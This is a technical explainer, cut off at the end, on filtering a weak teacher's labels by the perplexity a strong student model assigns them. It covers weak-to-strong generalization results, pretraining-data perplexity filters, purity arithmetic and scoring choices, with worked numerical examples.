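# Filtering weak labels by the perplexity a strong model assigns them

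## Weak labels, strong models and perplexity

Perplexity filtering is a way to clean a language model's training data when a less capable supervisor wrote it. The supervisor is the weak teacher, its answers are weak labels, and the more capable model trained on them is the strong student. Some weak labels are wrong. The filter computes each label's perplexity, the standard measure of how improbable the label is under the strong student's predictions. It keeps the labels with lower perplexity, in the hope that wrong ones tend to have higher perplexity.

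### Why anyone would train on a weaker teacher's answers

Developers steer today's models largely by having people write or rate answers, then training the model towards the answers those people prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model produces a million lines of intricate code, the people rating it may be weak teachers because they can't tell whether the code is safe to run.

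That situation is hard to study directly because nobody has the correct answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) therefore put a small model in the person's place and used questions whose answers they knew. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (continued its training on a narrower set of examples) with true labels. This small model then labelled fresh questions, and a much larger model learned from those labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the true labels, which gives a ceiling for performance.

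Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one of their side experiments, on image recognition, the weak teacher was an old image classifier named AlexNet, which scored 56.6%. The student, a classifier built on a stronger vision model, scored 74.9% when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as with true ones. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the language experiments with open models, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its errors, has a PGR of 0.

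Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their teachers in almost every case, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. Its size varied a lot. On 22 language datasets, which they recast as yes-or-no questions, PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, it was usually around 10%. EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion, and the student outperformed its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

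Burns and colleagues suggest that a larger model can outperform the teacher it imitates because pretraining has already given it most of what the task needs, so the labels only have to elicit it. Theorists have since worked through simpler cases. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the assumptions behind earlier explanations: the student has more capacity than the teacher, is more heavily regularized (constrained to keep its fit simple), or stops training before it learns the teacher's errors.

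Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, have a version that fits in two lines. Their student is a linear model, so it can represent some patterns of error and is blind to others. Split the teacher's error into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it cannot. In the simplest case the squared errors are

$$\text{teacher} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + A,$$

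where $A$ is the error the student would make even with true labels. The student wins exactly when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. In one of their examples, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one world and 6 in another. Fine-tuning a language model is not linear, so this is a guide to intuition and no more, but it does suggest that a count of the teacher's mistakes is a poor predictor of what the student will pick up.

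### The mistakes that do get through

Students also learn some of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues found that the rate at which students agreed with their teachers was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers.

The student learns to copy the teacher gradually. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell. On the reply-preference task, it fell well before one full pass through the data. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 on reply preferences, but finding that peak requires the true answers.

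The student's performance also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial teachers on a set of science questions. When the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, it barely improved on the teacher. When they instead flipped true labels at random until the accuracy matched that teacher's, the same kind of student did substantially better than its labels. In a more extreme test, they made imitation trivial by including the teacher's label in every question, and average PGR dropped to 0.002.

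They also tried a filter based on the teacher's confidence, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were very bad (around 60% accurate) but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The perplexity filter instead uses a signal from the student, which may have information the teacher lacks.

### How much is still missing

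Burns and colleagues' weak labels for language tasks were yes-or-no probabilities, so they contain no written answer that a filter could score. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match because its weak labels are written-out solutions to maths problems. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on unfiltered solutions from the 8-billion version gave a PGR of only 7% on grade-school problems and 36% on harder, competition-style problems. A pair of DeepSeek models of similar sizes reached 51% and 66%.

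The spread is just as wide in newer work. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a different yardstick: they take the improvement that true labels give over the untrained student, and ask what fraction of it weak labels deliver. On multiple-choice knowledge questions the answer for unfiltered labels ran from 12% to 87%, counting only students larger than their teachers. The 12% case is a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which scored 73.8% untrained, 74.7% after training on weak labels and 81.2% after training on true ones. (These percentages are not PGR, since PGR counts from the teacher's score, so it makes no sense to line them up against Shi and colleagues' figures.)

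Better training methods have nearly closed the gap on one small benchmark, a dataset of chat preferences. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on this dataset and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then searched for 800 cumulative hours and reached 0.97. However, the agents could submit to the test as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test set closer to a tuning set. They also tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production-scale Claude model, where it gained half a point, within the noise. Near-complete recovery is therefore possible with small models and a lot of search, but nobody has shown a method that carries over reliably.

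### Next-token probabilities and the fine-tuning loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where *blue*, *green* and *clear* are likely continuations and *refrigerator* is not.

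To get the probability of a whole answer, multiply. If the question is $x$ and the answer consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability the model assigns to one token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The model computes these probabilities without generating any text.

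Fine-tuning on such an answer means adjusting the model's weights so as to lower a loss, usually the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$L(x, y) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The logarithm is natural, here and below. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable token adds a lot. The loss does not depend on whether the label is correct. If the teacher wrote that 7 times 8 is 54, each training step raises the probability of "54" after that question, just as it would have raised the probability of "56" if the teacher had written that. Only the student's earlier training and the other examples can counteract a wrong label, which is the basic reason to remove wrong labels before training.

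### Perplexity, given the question

Perplexity is the exponential of that same average:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right) = e^{L(x,y)}.$$

If the model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 0.144. The natural logarithm of 0.144 is about −1.94, and a quarter of that is −0.48, so the perplexity is $e^{0.48}$, or about 1.62. Equivalently, it is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the fourth root of 0.144, or about 0.616. Loosely, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 1.62 equally likely tokens. Perplexity has a minimum of 1, when the model gives every token probability 1, and no maximum.

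The question is in the context but contributes no terms to the average. Including it matters especially for short answers. A model assigns "56" a low probability without context, but a probability close to 1 after "What is 7 times 8?"

People mostly use perplexity to evaluate language models. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* present it as the standard measure, where the better model is the one with lower perplexity on real text it has never seen. (The notes use base-2 logarithms and powers of 2, which gives the same value.) This evaluation assumes the text is good. A label filter uses perplexity to judge the text instead, with the model held fixed, and there a low value is a much less reliable sign of quality. It shows that the answer is close to what the model would have written, but whether the answer is also correct depends on the model.

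Because the exponential function is increasing, sorting answers by perplexity from low to high gives the same order as sorting them by average log-probability from high to low. Perplexity, average log-probability and the fine-tuning loss before training starts can each be computed from either of the others, so a cut-off on one can be converted into a cut-off on another. For example, keeping every answer with perplexity below 1.62 is the same as keeping every answer with average log-probability above −0.48, or with initial loss below 0.48.

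Total log-probability is another matter. Compare the four-token answer with an eight-token answer in which every token has probability 0.7:

| Answer | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | −1.94 | −0.48 | 1.62 |
| Long | 8 | −2.85 | −0.36 | 1.43 |

The short answer ranks higher by the total, but the long one ranks higher by the average, and therefore by perplexity. The two rankings can differ only when the answers have different numbers of tokens, as written-out solutions nearly always do.

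EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that longer texts tend to have lower total probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. Ranking answers by total probability therefore favours short ones. Dividing the log-probability by the token count corrects for this, but makes the result depend on how the model splits text into tokens. Two models that split a text into different numbers of tokens will give different averages even if they assign it the same total probability. A perplexity of 1.6 from one model family is therefore not comparable with a 1.6 from another, and a cut-off chosen for one model should not be expected to work for another.

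Averaging also lets easy tokens dilute the effect of hard ones. Adding twelve tokens of probability 0.99 to the four-token answer, such as filler that restates the question, lowers the perplexity from 1.62 to 1.14, even though the original four tokens are as surprising as before.

### The method in two sentences

The filter uses a copy of the strong student, called the scoring model, to compute the perplexity of each weak label given its question. With one teacher, it keeps the labels whose perplexity is below a chosen cut-off. When several teachers answer the same question, it keeps the answer with the lowest perplexity.

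Perplexity filtering is attractive because computing the scores requires no true answers. A cut-off can discard a question altogether, whereas picking the best-scoring of several answers, as MACPO (a training method that uses several weak teachers) does, always keeps one, even if every teacher got the question wrong. In both forms, the scores depend on which copy of the student computes them, because fine-tuning on weak labels tends to lower their loss, and therefore their perplexity, whether the labels are right or wrong.

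Purity and retention describe what such a filter does to a dataset. Purity is the share of kept labels that are correct, and retention is the share of all labels that the filter keeps. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly, and a cut-off keeps 400 labels, of which 320 are correct. Purity rises from 60% to 80%, and retention is 40%. The filter has discarded 280 correct labels and 320 wrong ones.

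## Why a strong model's surprise might reveal a wrong label

If a strong student can already solve most of the math problems that its weak teacher gets wrong, it assigns a low probability to the teacher's wrong answers, which gives those answers a high perplexity. The filter can then use the student's predictions as a rough answer key, without anyone having to write the correct answers.

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) takes high perplexity as a sign that a weak label may contain noise, and also cites three earlier works to support keeping the label with the lowest perplexity. All three study pretraining data, the huge collections of mostly web text from which a language model first learns. Two of them give some support to keeping the lowest-perplexity text, but the third found that this text was the worst to keep.

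### The three works behind the rule

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline that turns Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into text sorted by language. The pipeline scores each page by its perplexity under a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, using counts from Wikipedia. A low perplexity therefore means that a page reads like Wikipedia. Wenzek and colleagues split each language's pages into equal thirds by perplexity and trained word embeddings (numerical representations of words) on each third. On a test of analogies between English words, the embeddings scored 77.9 when trained on the lowest-perplexity third, 74.2 on the middle third and 62.0 on the highest. The order was the same in Polish, with a smaller spread.

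That supports "lower is better", but Wenzek and colleagues decided not to delete anything based on its score. The high-perplexity third contained lists of keywords, but also chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, some of which they thought could be useful. *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the same kind of data for sentences that translate each other, kept only the low-perplexity pages.

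Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, also used a 5-gram model of Wikipedia, and they did throw text away. They filtered two web datasets, C4 and the noisier OSCAR, and repeated what remained until the filtered and unfiltered models had trained on the same number of tokens. These are their average scores on 19 language tasks:

| Dataset | Parameters of the trained model | All text | Lowest quarter | Lowest half | Middle half |
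|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 billion | 20.9 | 21.0 | 21.3 | – |
| C4 | 4.2 billion | 22.2 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| OSCAR | 2.8 billion | 19.4 | 20.1 | – | – |
| OSCAR | 4.2 billion | 21.4 | 23.3 | – | – |

The larger models clearly gained, but the smaller model's gain on C4 is within the noise. The second row also compares the low end of the range with the middle, using 89 billion tokens from each. The low end does better by 0.7 points, but I wouldn't put much weight on this because the unfiltered runs in that row have a standard error of 1.4. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend keeping such filters for noisy datasets.

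In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest comparison of the three. They scored a sample of Common Crawl with language models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. They then kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the text from the bottom, middle or top of each perplexity ranking, and trained a new model from scratch on each selection. Selections from the middle did best: with the 52-billion-parameter scorer, training on the middle half of the data gave 0.97% better perplexity on held-out web text than training on everything, and the middle 30% did nearly as well (0.80%).

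Training on the lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results, and they were even worse when a larger model had chosen the text. Marion and colleagues conclude that training on the "easiest" examples degrades performance. Their work supports the idea that perplexity is informative about which text to train on, but it contradicts the rule that Lyu and colleagues cite it to support. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) also cites this work while keeping the examples with the lowest perplexity.

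Marion and colleagues judged most of their models by perplexity on unfiltered web text, which puts models trained on an unusual subset of the web at a disadvantage. Muennighoff and colleagues avoided this measure for that reason. But the highest-perplexity text is also an unusual subset, and models trained on it still did better than models trained on the lowest-perplexity text.

Marion and colleagues also varied the scorer's training. A scorer that had seen only 14% of its training data barely distinguished useful text from the rest, while one that had seen 55% did about as well as a fully trained one. A scorer trained on Wikipedia chose better text than one trained on Common Crawl, but even with the Wikipedia scorer, the best choice was the middle 70%.

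### Later filters for web text

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, followed up with a scorer of only 125 million parameters, which they trained on a random part of the dataset it was going to score. They tried low, middle and high ranges on two datasets. On the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources from web pages to legal text, keeping the half with the *highest* perplexity worked best. On Dolma, which is mostly web pages, the middle half did. Average scores on 33 question-answering tasks rose as follows:

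| Dataset and range kept | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Pile, highest half | 13.73 to 15.62 | 18.63 to 20.67 |
| Dolma, middle half | 13.84 to 15.35 | 19.20 to 19.79 |

The averages don't show that the score for symbolic problem solving fell in all four comparisons, most sharply for the larger model on the Pile (4.88 to 2.91). The filter also changed the mix of subjects, cutting the shares of code and scientific papers on the Pile to a third or less.

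Ankner and colleagues suggest that the conflict with earlier work arises because the scorers measure different things. Low perplexity under a 5-gram model of Wikipedia means that a text resembles a clean collection, but under a scorer trained on the same mixture that it scores, it means something closer to "easy". This explains much of the conflict, but not why Marion and colleagues' Wikipedia-trained scorer also did best with text of middling perplexity.

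*DataComp-LM* (2024) fits the explanation better. It compared several filters on one pool of web text by training a 1-billion-parameter model identically on each selection. One filter kept the text with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This filter raised the average score over 22 tasks from 27.5, without the extra filter, to 29.0. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. The highest score, 30.2, came from fastText, a small, fast text classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from instruction-following examples and popular explanations on Reddit.

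Work since then mostly treats perplexity as an established method that classifiers have overtaken. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) counts both among the most widely used filters but describes classifiers as more effective. *propella-1* (2026) still lists perplexity filtering separately in a survey of methods, but the multilingual filters it describes rely on trained scorers and on language models as judges. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses an existing classifier as its baseline.

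Classifiers also make mistakes. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a faster substitute for perplexity, reports that a fastText classifier gave well-formed, informative text no chance of being high quality. One likely cause was that the classifier had learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality.

Perplexity is still used to filter fine-tuning data, but people disagree about whether to keep the examples with high or low perplexity. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes perplexity as common in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and lists two variants that select harder examples. *SynthCoder* (2025), which trains a code-completion model, discards the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest, on the grounds that the highest group contains more errors and the lowest contains what the model has already mastered.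 The first reason is also Lyu and colleagues' argument, while the second is a reason not to keep only the examples with the lowest perplexity.

### A wrong answer is usually well written

Even if every study of web text had favoured the lowest perplexity, using perplexity to filter weak labels would need a separate justification. Much of what a web filter removes is obviously bad. Wenzek and colleagues found that keyword lists had high perplexity and journalism had low perplexity, and a model can distinguish the two using only which words tend to follow which.

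A weak label usually has no such fault. If the teacher is a language model, a wrong answer is normally grammatical, on topic and laid out like a good one, but contains a false number or claim. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four tokens, so a question several lines earlier can't affect how it scores a conclusion. The pretraining studies above measured how good the resulting model was, not how many true and false statements their filters kept.

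The strong student is a far better reader than a 5-gram model, so it may notice a false number. Averaging can still dilute that surprise. Imagine a correct solution of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9 under the student, and two variations on it:

| Solution | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the student's style | 100 tokens at 0.9 | 1.11 |
| One wrong digit, in the student's style | 99 tokens at 0.9, one at 0.01 | 1.16 |
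| Correct, in a less familiar style | 100 tokens at 0.85 | 1.18 |

The student assigns the wrong digit a very low probability, but the wrong solution still has lower perplexity than the correct one, which is written in an unfamiliar style. Perplexity measures how closely an answer matches what the student would have written, and that depends only partly on whether the answer is correct.

The steps after an error may not help much in detecting it, because the student scores them with the mistake already in the context. If the teacher writes 54 for 7 times 8 and then has to add 10, "64" is a likely continuation, and the rest of the solution can have ordinary perplexity.

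Because the analogy is weak, Marion and colleagues' result is also limited as evidence against the filter. They trained their models from scratch, and those models may have had little to learn from easy text. A strong student is already pretrained, and if Burns and colleagues are right that weak labels mainly elicit what it can already do, an easy but correct label may be good enough. Testing this requires experiments with weak labels.

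Another difference favours Lyu and colleagues' version of the filter. They compare several answers to the *same* question, so its difficulty affects all the candidates. A cut-off compares answers to different questions, as web filters compare pages on different subjects, so a correct answer to a hard question can easily have a higher perplexity than a wrong answer to an easy one.

### What has to be true of the student

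The case for the filter comes down to three assumptions:

1. The strong student knows more than the weak teacher about the questions in the dataset.
2. This knowledge shows up in the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the teacher's answers.
3. The teacher's errors are not also the student's errors.

They are easiest to see with answers of a single token, where perplexity is just 1 divided by the token's probability. The probabilities below are invented:

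| The student... | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the teacher's wrong answer | Perplexity if right | Perplexity if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows the answer | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 50 |
| has no idea | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| tends to make the same mistake | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

In the first row, almost any sensible cut-off separates the right label from the wrong one. In the second, perplexity doesn't distinguish them. In the third, the wrong label has the lower perplexity, so the filter is more likely to keep it than the right one.

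A student that is stronger in general can be weaker on the questions at hand. Wang and Shi (2025) give an example in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*. They gave language models small logic puzzles with yes-or-no answers and measured what share of the probability on "yes" and "no" went to the correct answer. Of the ten open models, Mistral's 8x7B model did best overall, with an average of 72%, and Llama 2 7B did worst, with 34%.

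Suppose that if it isn't raining, Ann is out. Ann isn't out, so we can infer that it is raining. When asked whether the conclusion follows in valid arguments of this form, the Mistral model gave the correct answer, "yes", an average probability of only 2%, while Llama 2 7B gave it 32%. If the Mistral model had scored labels for these puzzles, it would have assigned "no" a far lower perplexity than "yes" in nearly every case. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may handle this form well, but an overall score could hide a similar gap on other problems.

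(Wang and Shi also report that perplexity is a poor guide to performance on their puzzles. They mean the perplexity of the question, so this says little about a filter that scores answers.)

The filter depends on the student's knowledge showing in the probabilities it assigns. A student may be able to reach an answer only by working through it. For example, it might reliably multiply two four-digit numbers when it can write out the steps, but still give the correct product a low probability when that product comes straight after the question, because a label with no working gives it no room to calculate. Long labels have the opposite problem. As in the 100-token example, the student may give the error a low probability, but averaging over the whole label hides it.

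The filter tends to keep shared errors, which are mistakes in the weak labels to which the strong student also assigns a high probability. Models that learned from similar text may well pick up similar misconceptions. Training on weak labels can also create shared errors, and the student in Lyu and colleagues' method is trained on them before it scores any labels.

The last of the three may matter most. Suppose a teacher and a student each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the student is no more likely to be right on the questions the teacher got right than on the others. Each question has ten equally popular wrong answers, and a filter keeps a label only when it matches the student's first choice. The student agrees with 360 of the 600 correct labels. On the 400 questions the teacher got wrong, the student is also wrong 160 times, but it gives the teacher's wrong answer in only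 about 16 of those. The filter therefore keeps about 376 labels, of which 96% are correct, even though the student is no more accurate than the teacher.

Suppose instead that the two models always make the same mistake when both are wrong. The filter then keeps all 160 of those labels, and the share of kept labels that are correct drops to 69%. Real models will usually fall somewhere between these two cases. They also tend to get the same questions wrong, which this example ignores. The first assumption is therefore stronger than the filter needs, provided that the models make different errors.

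### How much purer the labels become

Whatever the reasons behind it, the filter's effect on purity depends on three numbers. Let $p$ be the share of labels that are correct before filtering, $a$ the share of correct labels that the filter keeps, and $b$ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. Then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If 600 of 1,000 labels are correct, a filter that keeps 80% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones will keep 480 correct and 160 wrong, raising purity from 60% to 75%. A filter that kept 64% of each kind would also keep 640 labels, but purity would stay at 60%, as with a random draw. Purity rises only if the filter keeps correct labels at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the original rates were reversed, so that the filter kept 40% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, purity would fall to 43%.

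The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of correct labels for each wrong one:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

The filter multiplies the odds by $a/b$. In the example, $a/b$ is 2, so 1.5 correct labels for each wrong one become 3. What this achieves depends on the starting point:

| Correct before filtering | Purity when $a/b = 2$ | $a/b$ needed for 90% purity |
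|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 21 |
| 60% | 75% | 6 |
| 80% | 89% | 2.25 |
| 90% | 95% | 1 |

Filtering is hardest where the teacher is weakest. If 30% of the labels are correct, the filter must keep correct labels at 21 times the rate of wrong ones to raise that share to 90%. The questions there are also likely to be hard, so the student may be unreliable on them too.

A higher share of correct labels doesn't guarantee a better student. In the main example, the filter discards 120 correct labels and keeps the 160 wrong ones that the student found least surprising. Burns and colleagues found that errors a student can easily reproduce do more harm than the same number of random errors. If the remaining errors are easy to reproduce, the rise from 60% to 75% correct overstates the benefit.

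### Measurements of loss as an error detector

A direct test of the assumptions is to take labels whose correctness is known, rank them by the model's loss, and count how many of the wrong ones are near the top. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) did this with human-labelled datasets in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the task, computed its loss on examples outside its training set, and inspected those with the highest loss first. This ranking found errors significantly better than more complicated methods from earlier work.

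The measure combines precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, with recall, the share of all wrong labels that the method flags. The filter in the example above discards 360 labels, of which 240 are wrong, so its precision is 67%. Its recall is 60%, because there were 400 wrong labels in total. Flagging more labels usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this trade-off. On three datasets where people checked the suspected errors, including film and product reviews, pretrained models beat existing methods by 9 to 36 percentage points on this measure.

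This is good evidence that a model's loss can reveal wrong labels. It is much more relevant to the weak-label filter than any evidence from pretraining, because it measures label errors rather than the quality of web pages. Chong and colleagues also found that realistic errors taken from human annotators were harder to detect than the artificial errors in earlier tests. A weak teacher's mistakes are probably more like human errors than like random flips, so a test that corrupts labels at random would make the filter look better than it is.

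Their result can't be applied directly to written-out solutions. The review labels are categories, so they don't vary in style or length, and the loss reflects little besides the probability the model assigns to the category. The area under the curve also depends on how common errors are. A random ranking scores about 5% when one label in twenty is wrong and about 40% when two in five are. A figure from a fairly clean dataset therefore can't be used to predict what fraction of a weak teacher's labels will be correct after filtering.

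Most importantly, the labels came from people, and the model that scored them was not a strong student learning from a weaker model. Neither Chong and colleagues nor any of the pretraining studies measured how well a strong student's perplexity separates a weak teacher's right answers from its wrong ones, so they give no estimate, for weak labels, of $a$ and $b$, the two rates that determine whether the filter works.

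## Computing the score and setting a cut-off

The rates $a$ and $b$ can change with the copy of the student that computes the perplexities, the cut-off, and the tokens that count towards the score, so these must be chosen before measuring the rates.

Scoring an answer takes little compute. The scoring model reads the question and answer together in one forward pass (a single run of the text through the network), which gives a probability for every answer token. Writing an answer is much slower because the model needs another pass for each new token. Lyu and colleagues report that in the MACPO experiments, the 70-billion-parameter student took about two hours to write answers to its set of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes.

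### Choosing the scoring model

Before fine-tuning, the pretrained student has not seen the teacher's labels, so training on them cannot have biased its scores in their favour. However, it was trained mostly on web text, where a question may be followed by another question or an advertisement, so part of the perplexity reflects an unfamiliar format. Putting a few worked examples before the question reduces this problem, but the style of those examples also affects the scores.

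An instruction-tuned model has already been trained to respond to requests, so it assigns a higher probability to answers than to other continuations. It may also favor a particular kind of answer, such as one with a polite opening and numbered steps, and give a terse but correct label a high perplexity. Using such a model as the student also complicates experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, because it has usually learned from many good answers already, while the experiment is meant to imitate a situation in which nobody can supply them.

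The remaining option is to score with a copy of the strong model that has already trained on weak labels. This copy has learned the task and the format, but training has also lowered the perplexity of the labels it saw, including the wrong ones. MACPO uses such a copy. According to Lyu and colleagues' appendix, the student first trains on answers from only one of the three weak teachers, then scores new answers from all three to the same questions. That teacher therefore has an advantage, because the student has spent three passes through the data learning to imitate it. This bias is an inference from the training procedure, but it is easy to check by counting how often each teacher's answer gets the lowest perplexity, first with the pretrained student as the scorer and then with the trained copy.

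The bias may also compound over MACPO's several rounds, because each round's scorer is the student from the previous round, which trained on the labels its predecessor selected.

Splitting the questions in half solves part of the problem. One copy of the student trains on the first half and scores the second, while another does the reverse, so neither copy scores a label it trained on (Chong and colleagues took a similar precaution). But the teacher's systematic errors still appear in both halves. If the teacher always fails to convert minutes to hours, a copy can learn that error from one half and assign low perplexity to labels that repeat it in the other.

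If there are no correct answers for comparing these options, the pretrained model with a few worked examples seems safer to start with. An unfamiliar format raises the perplexity of both right and wrong labels, but training on weak labels lowers the perplexity of the teacher's mistakes in particular.

### The template and the tokens that count

A prompt template is the fixed text around a question, such as an instruction at the top and markers that show where the answer begins. Lyu and colleagues used one template for multi-turn conversations and another for single questions. The scoring template should normally match the one later used to train the student, and it must be the same for all labels that a filter compares.

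Such settings can change the score a lot. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a model's perplexity on a long text is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. It falls to 16.44 when the blocks overlap by half, because the tokens near the start of each block then have more context. Most weak labels fit into a model's context whole, so this problem rarely arises. But software that shortens long inputs can cut off the end of a long solution, and the score then leaves out the final answer.

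Only the answer's tokens should count. Software usually does this with a mask, which sets the question's terms aside before taking the average. Without the mask, the question can swamp the answer. Take a question of 60 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 2, and two possible answers of four tokens each:

| | Perplexity of the answer alone | Perplexity of question and answer together |
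|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1.62 | 6.72 |
| Second answer | 3.00 | 6.98 |

Both columns give the same ranking because the question is the same. But across different questions, the second column mostly measures how predictable the question is.

Another choice is whether to count the token that marks the end of an answer. Suppose a label is just "56", and the student gives that token a probability of 0.9. The student would normally go on to explain, so it gives only 0.2 to stopping there. The perplexity is 1.11 without the end marker and 2.36 with it. Counting the marker makes sense if short answers are suspicious in themselves, but otherwise it penalizes labels just for being short.

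### Reasoning, final answer or both

For written-out solutions, the score can cover the whole text or only the final answer. In the earlier mistake, the teacher is asked for 7 × 8 + 10, writes 54 for 7 × 8, and so gets 64.

| Tokens in the score | What the scoring model sees first | Effect on this label |
|---|---|---|
| The whole solution | The question | The surprising "54" raises the score, but the other tokens dilute it |
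| The final "64" | The question and the teacher's working | "64" follows from the working, so it gets a low perplexity |
| The final "64" | The question alone | "64" gets a high perplexity if the student can do the sum without working |

Scoring the final answer after the teacher's working is a poor way to catch errors. It mainly tests whether the answer agrees with the working, so it would catch a teacher who worked out 66 and then wrote 64. Scoring the final answer straight after the question avoids this, but it suits only problems that the student can solve without working.

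The choice also depends on what the student will train on. If it will learn the whole solution, a label with the right final answer but faulty working is still bad, and a score for the final answer alone can't detect it. One compromise is to compute both scores and drop a label if either is high, though this also discards more correct labels. Another way to address dilution is to score the solution in short steps, which a later section covers.

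A related problem arises with long documents. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a revised perplexity, LongPPL, and report that it has a correlation of −0.96 with results on long-context benchmarks and predicts them much better than ordinary perplexity does. They also propose a training loss that gives more weight to key tokens. Their aim is to evaluate models, so this isn't evidence about wrong labels, but it supports the suspicion that an average over every token can miss the few that matter.

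### Dividing by length

Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens, but averages over fewer tokens vary more. If the surprise of individual tokens has a standard deviation of $s$ and the tokens are roughly independent, the average over $T$ tokens has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{T}$, which is $0.32s$ for 10 tokens and $0.05s$ for 400. Short answers will therefore be over-represented at both ends of the ranking, and a strict cut-off may keep mostly short answers even if they are no more accurate. A simple remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each band of lengths.

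The computation should add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product over many tokens can round to zero. In single precision, which many programs use, this happens after about 150 tokens if each has a probability of 0.5.

### The formula printed in MACPO

Anyone who implements MACPO's filter from its equations will run into an error. The formula that Lyu and colleagues print has a sum of token probabilities where perplexity has a product. With $p_m$ for the probability of the $m$-th token, the two are

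$$\text{printed:}\quad \sqrt[n]{\frac{1}{\sum_{m} p_m}} \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity:}\quad \sqrt[T]{\frac{1}{\prod_{m} p_m}}$$

The four probabilities in the earlier example, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, have a product of 0.144, and the fourth root of 1/0.144 gives the correct perplexity of 1.62. Using their sum, 2.6, instead of their product gives about 0.79, which must be wrong because perplexity can't be below 1.

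The error would matter a great deal if the code contained it. Lyu and colleagues don't define $n$. If it is the number of tokens, as in the calculation above, the formula favours short answers:

| Answer | Perplexity | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

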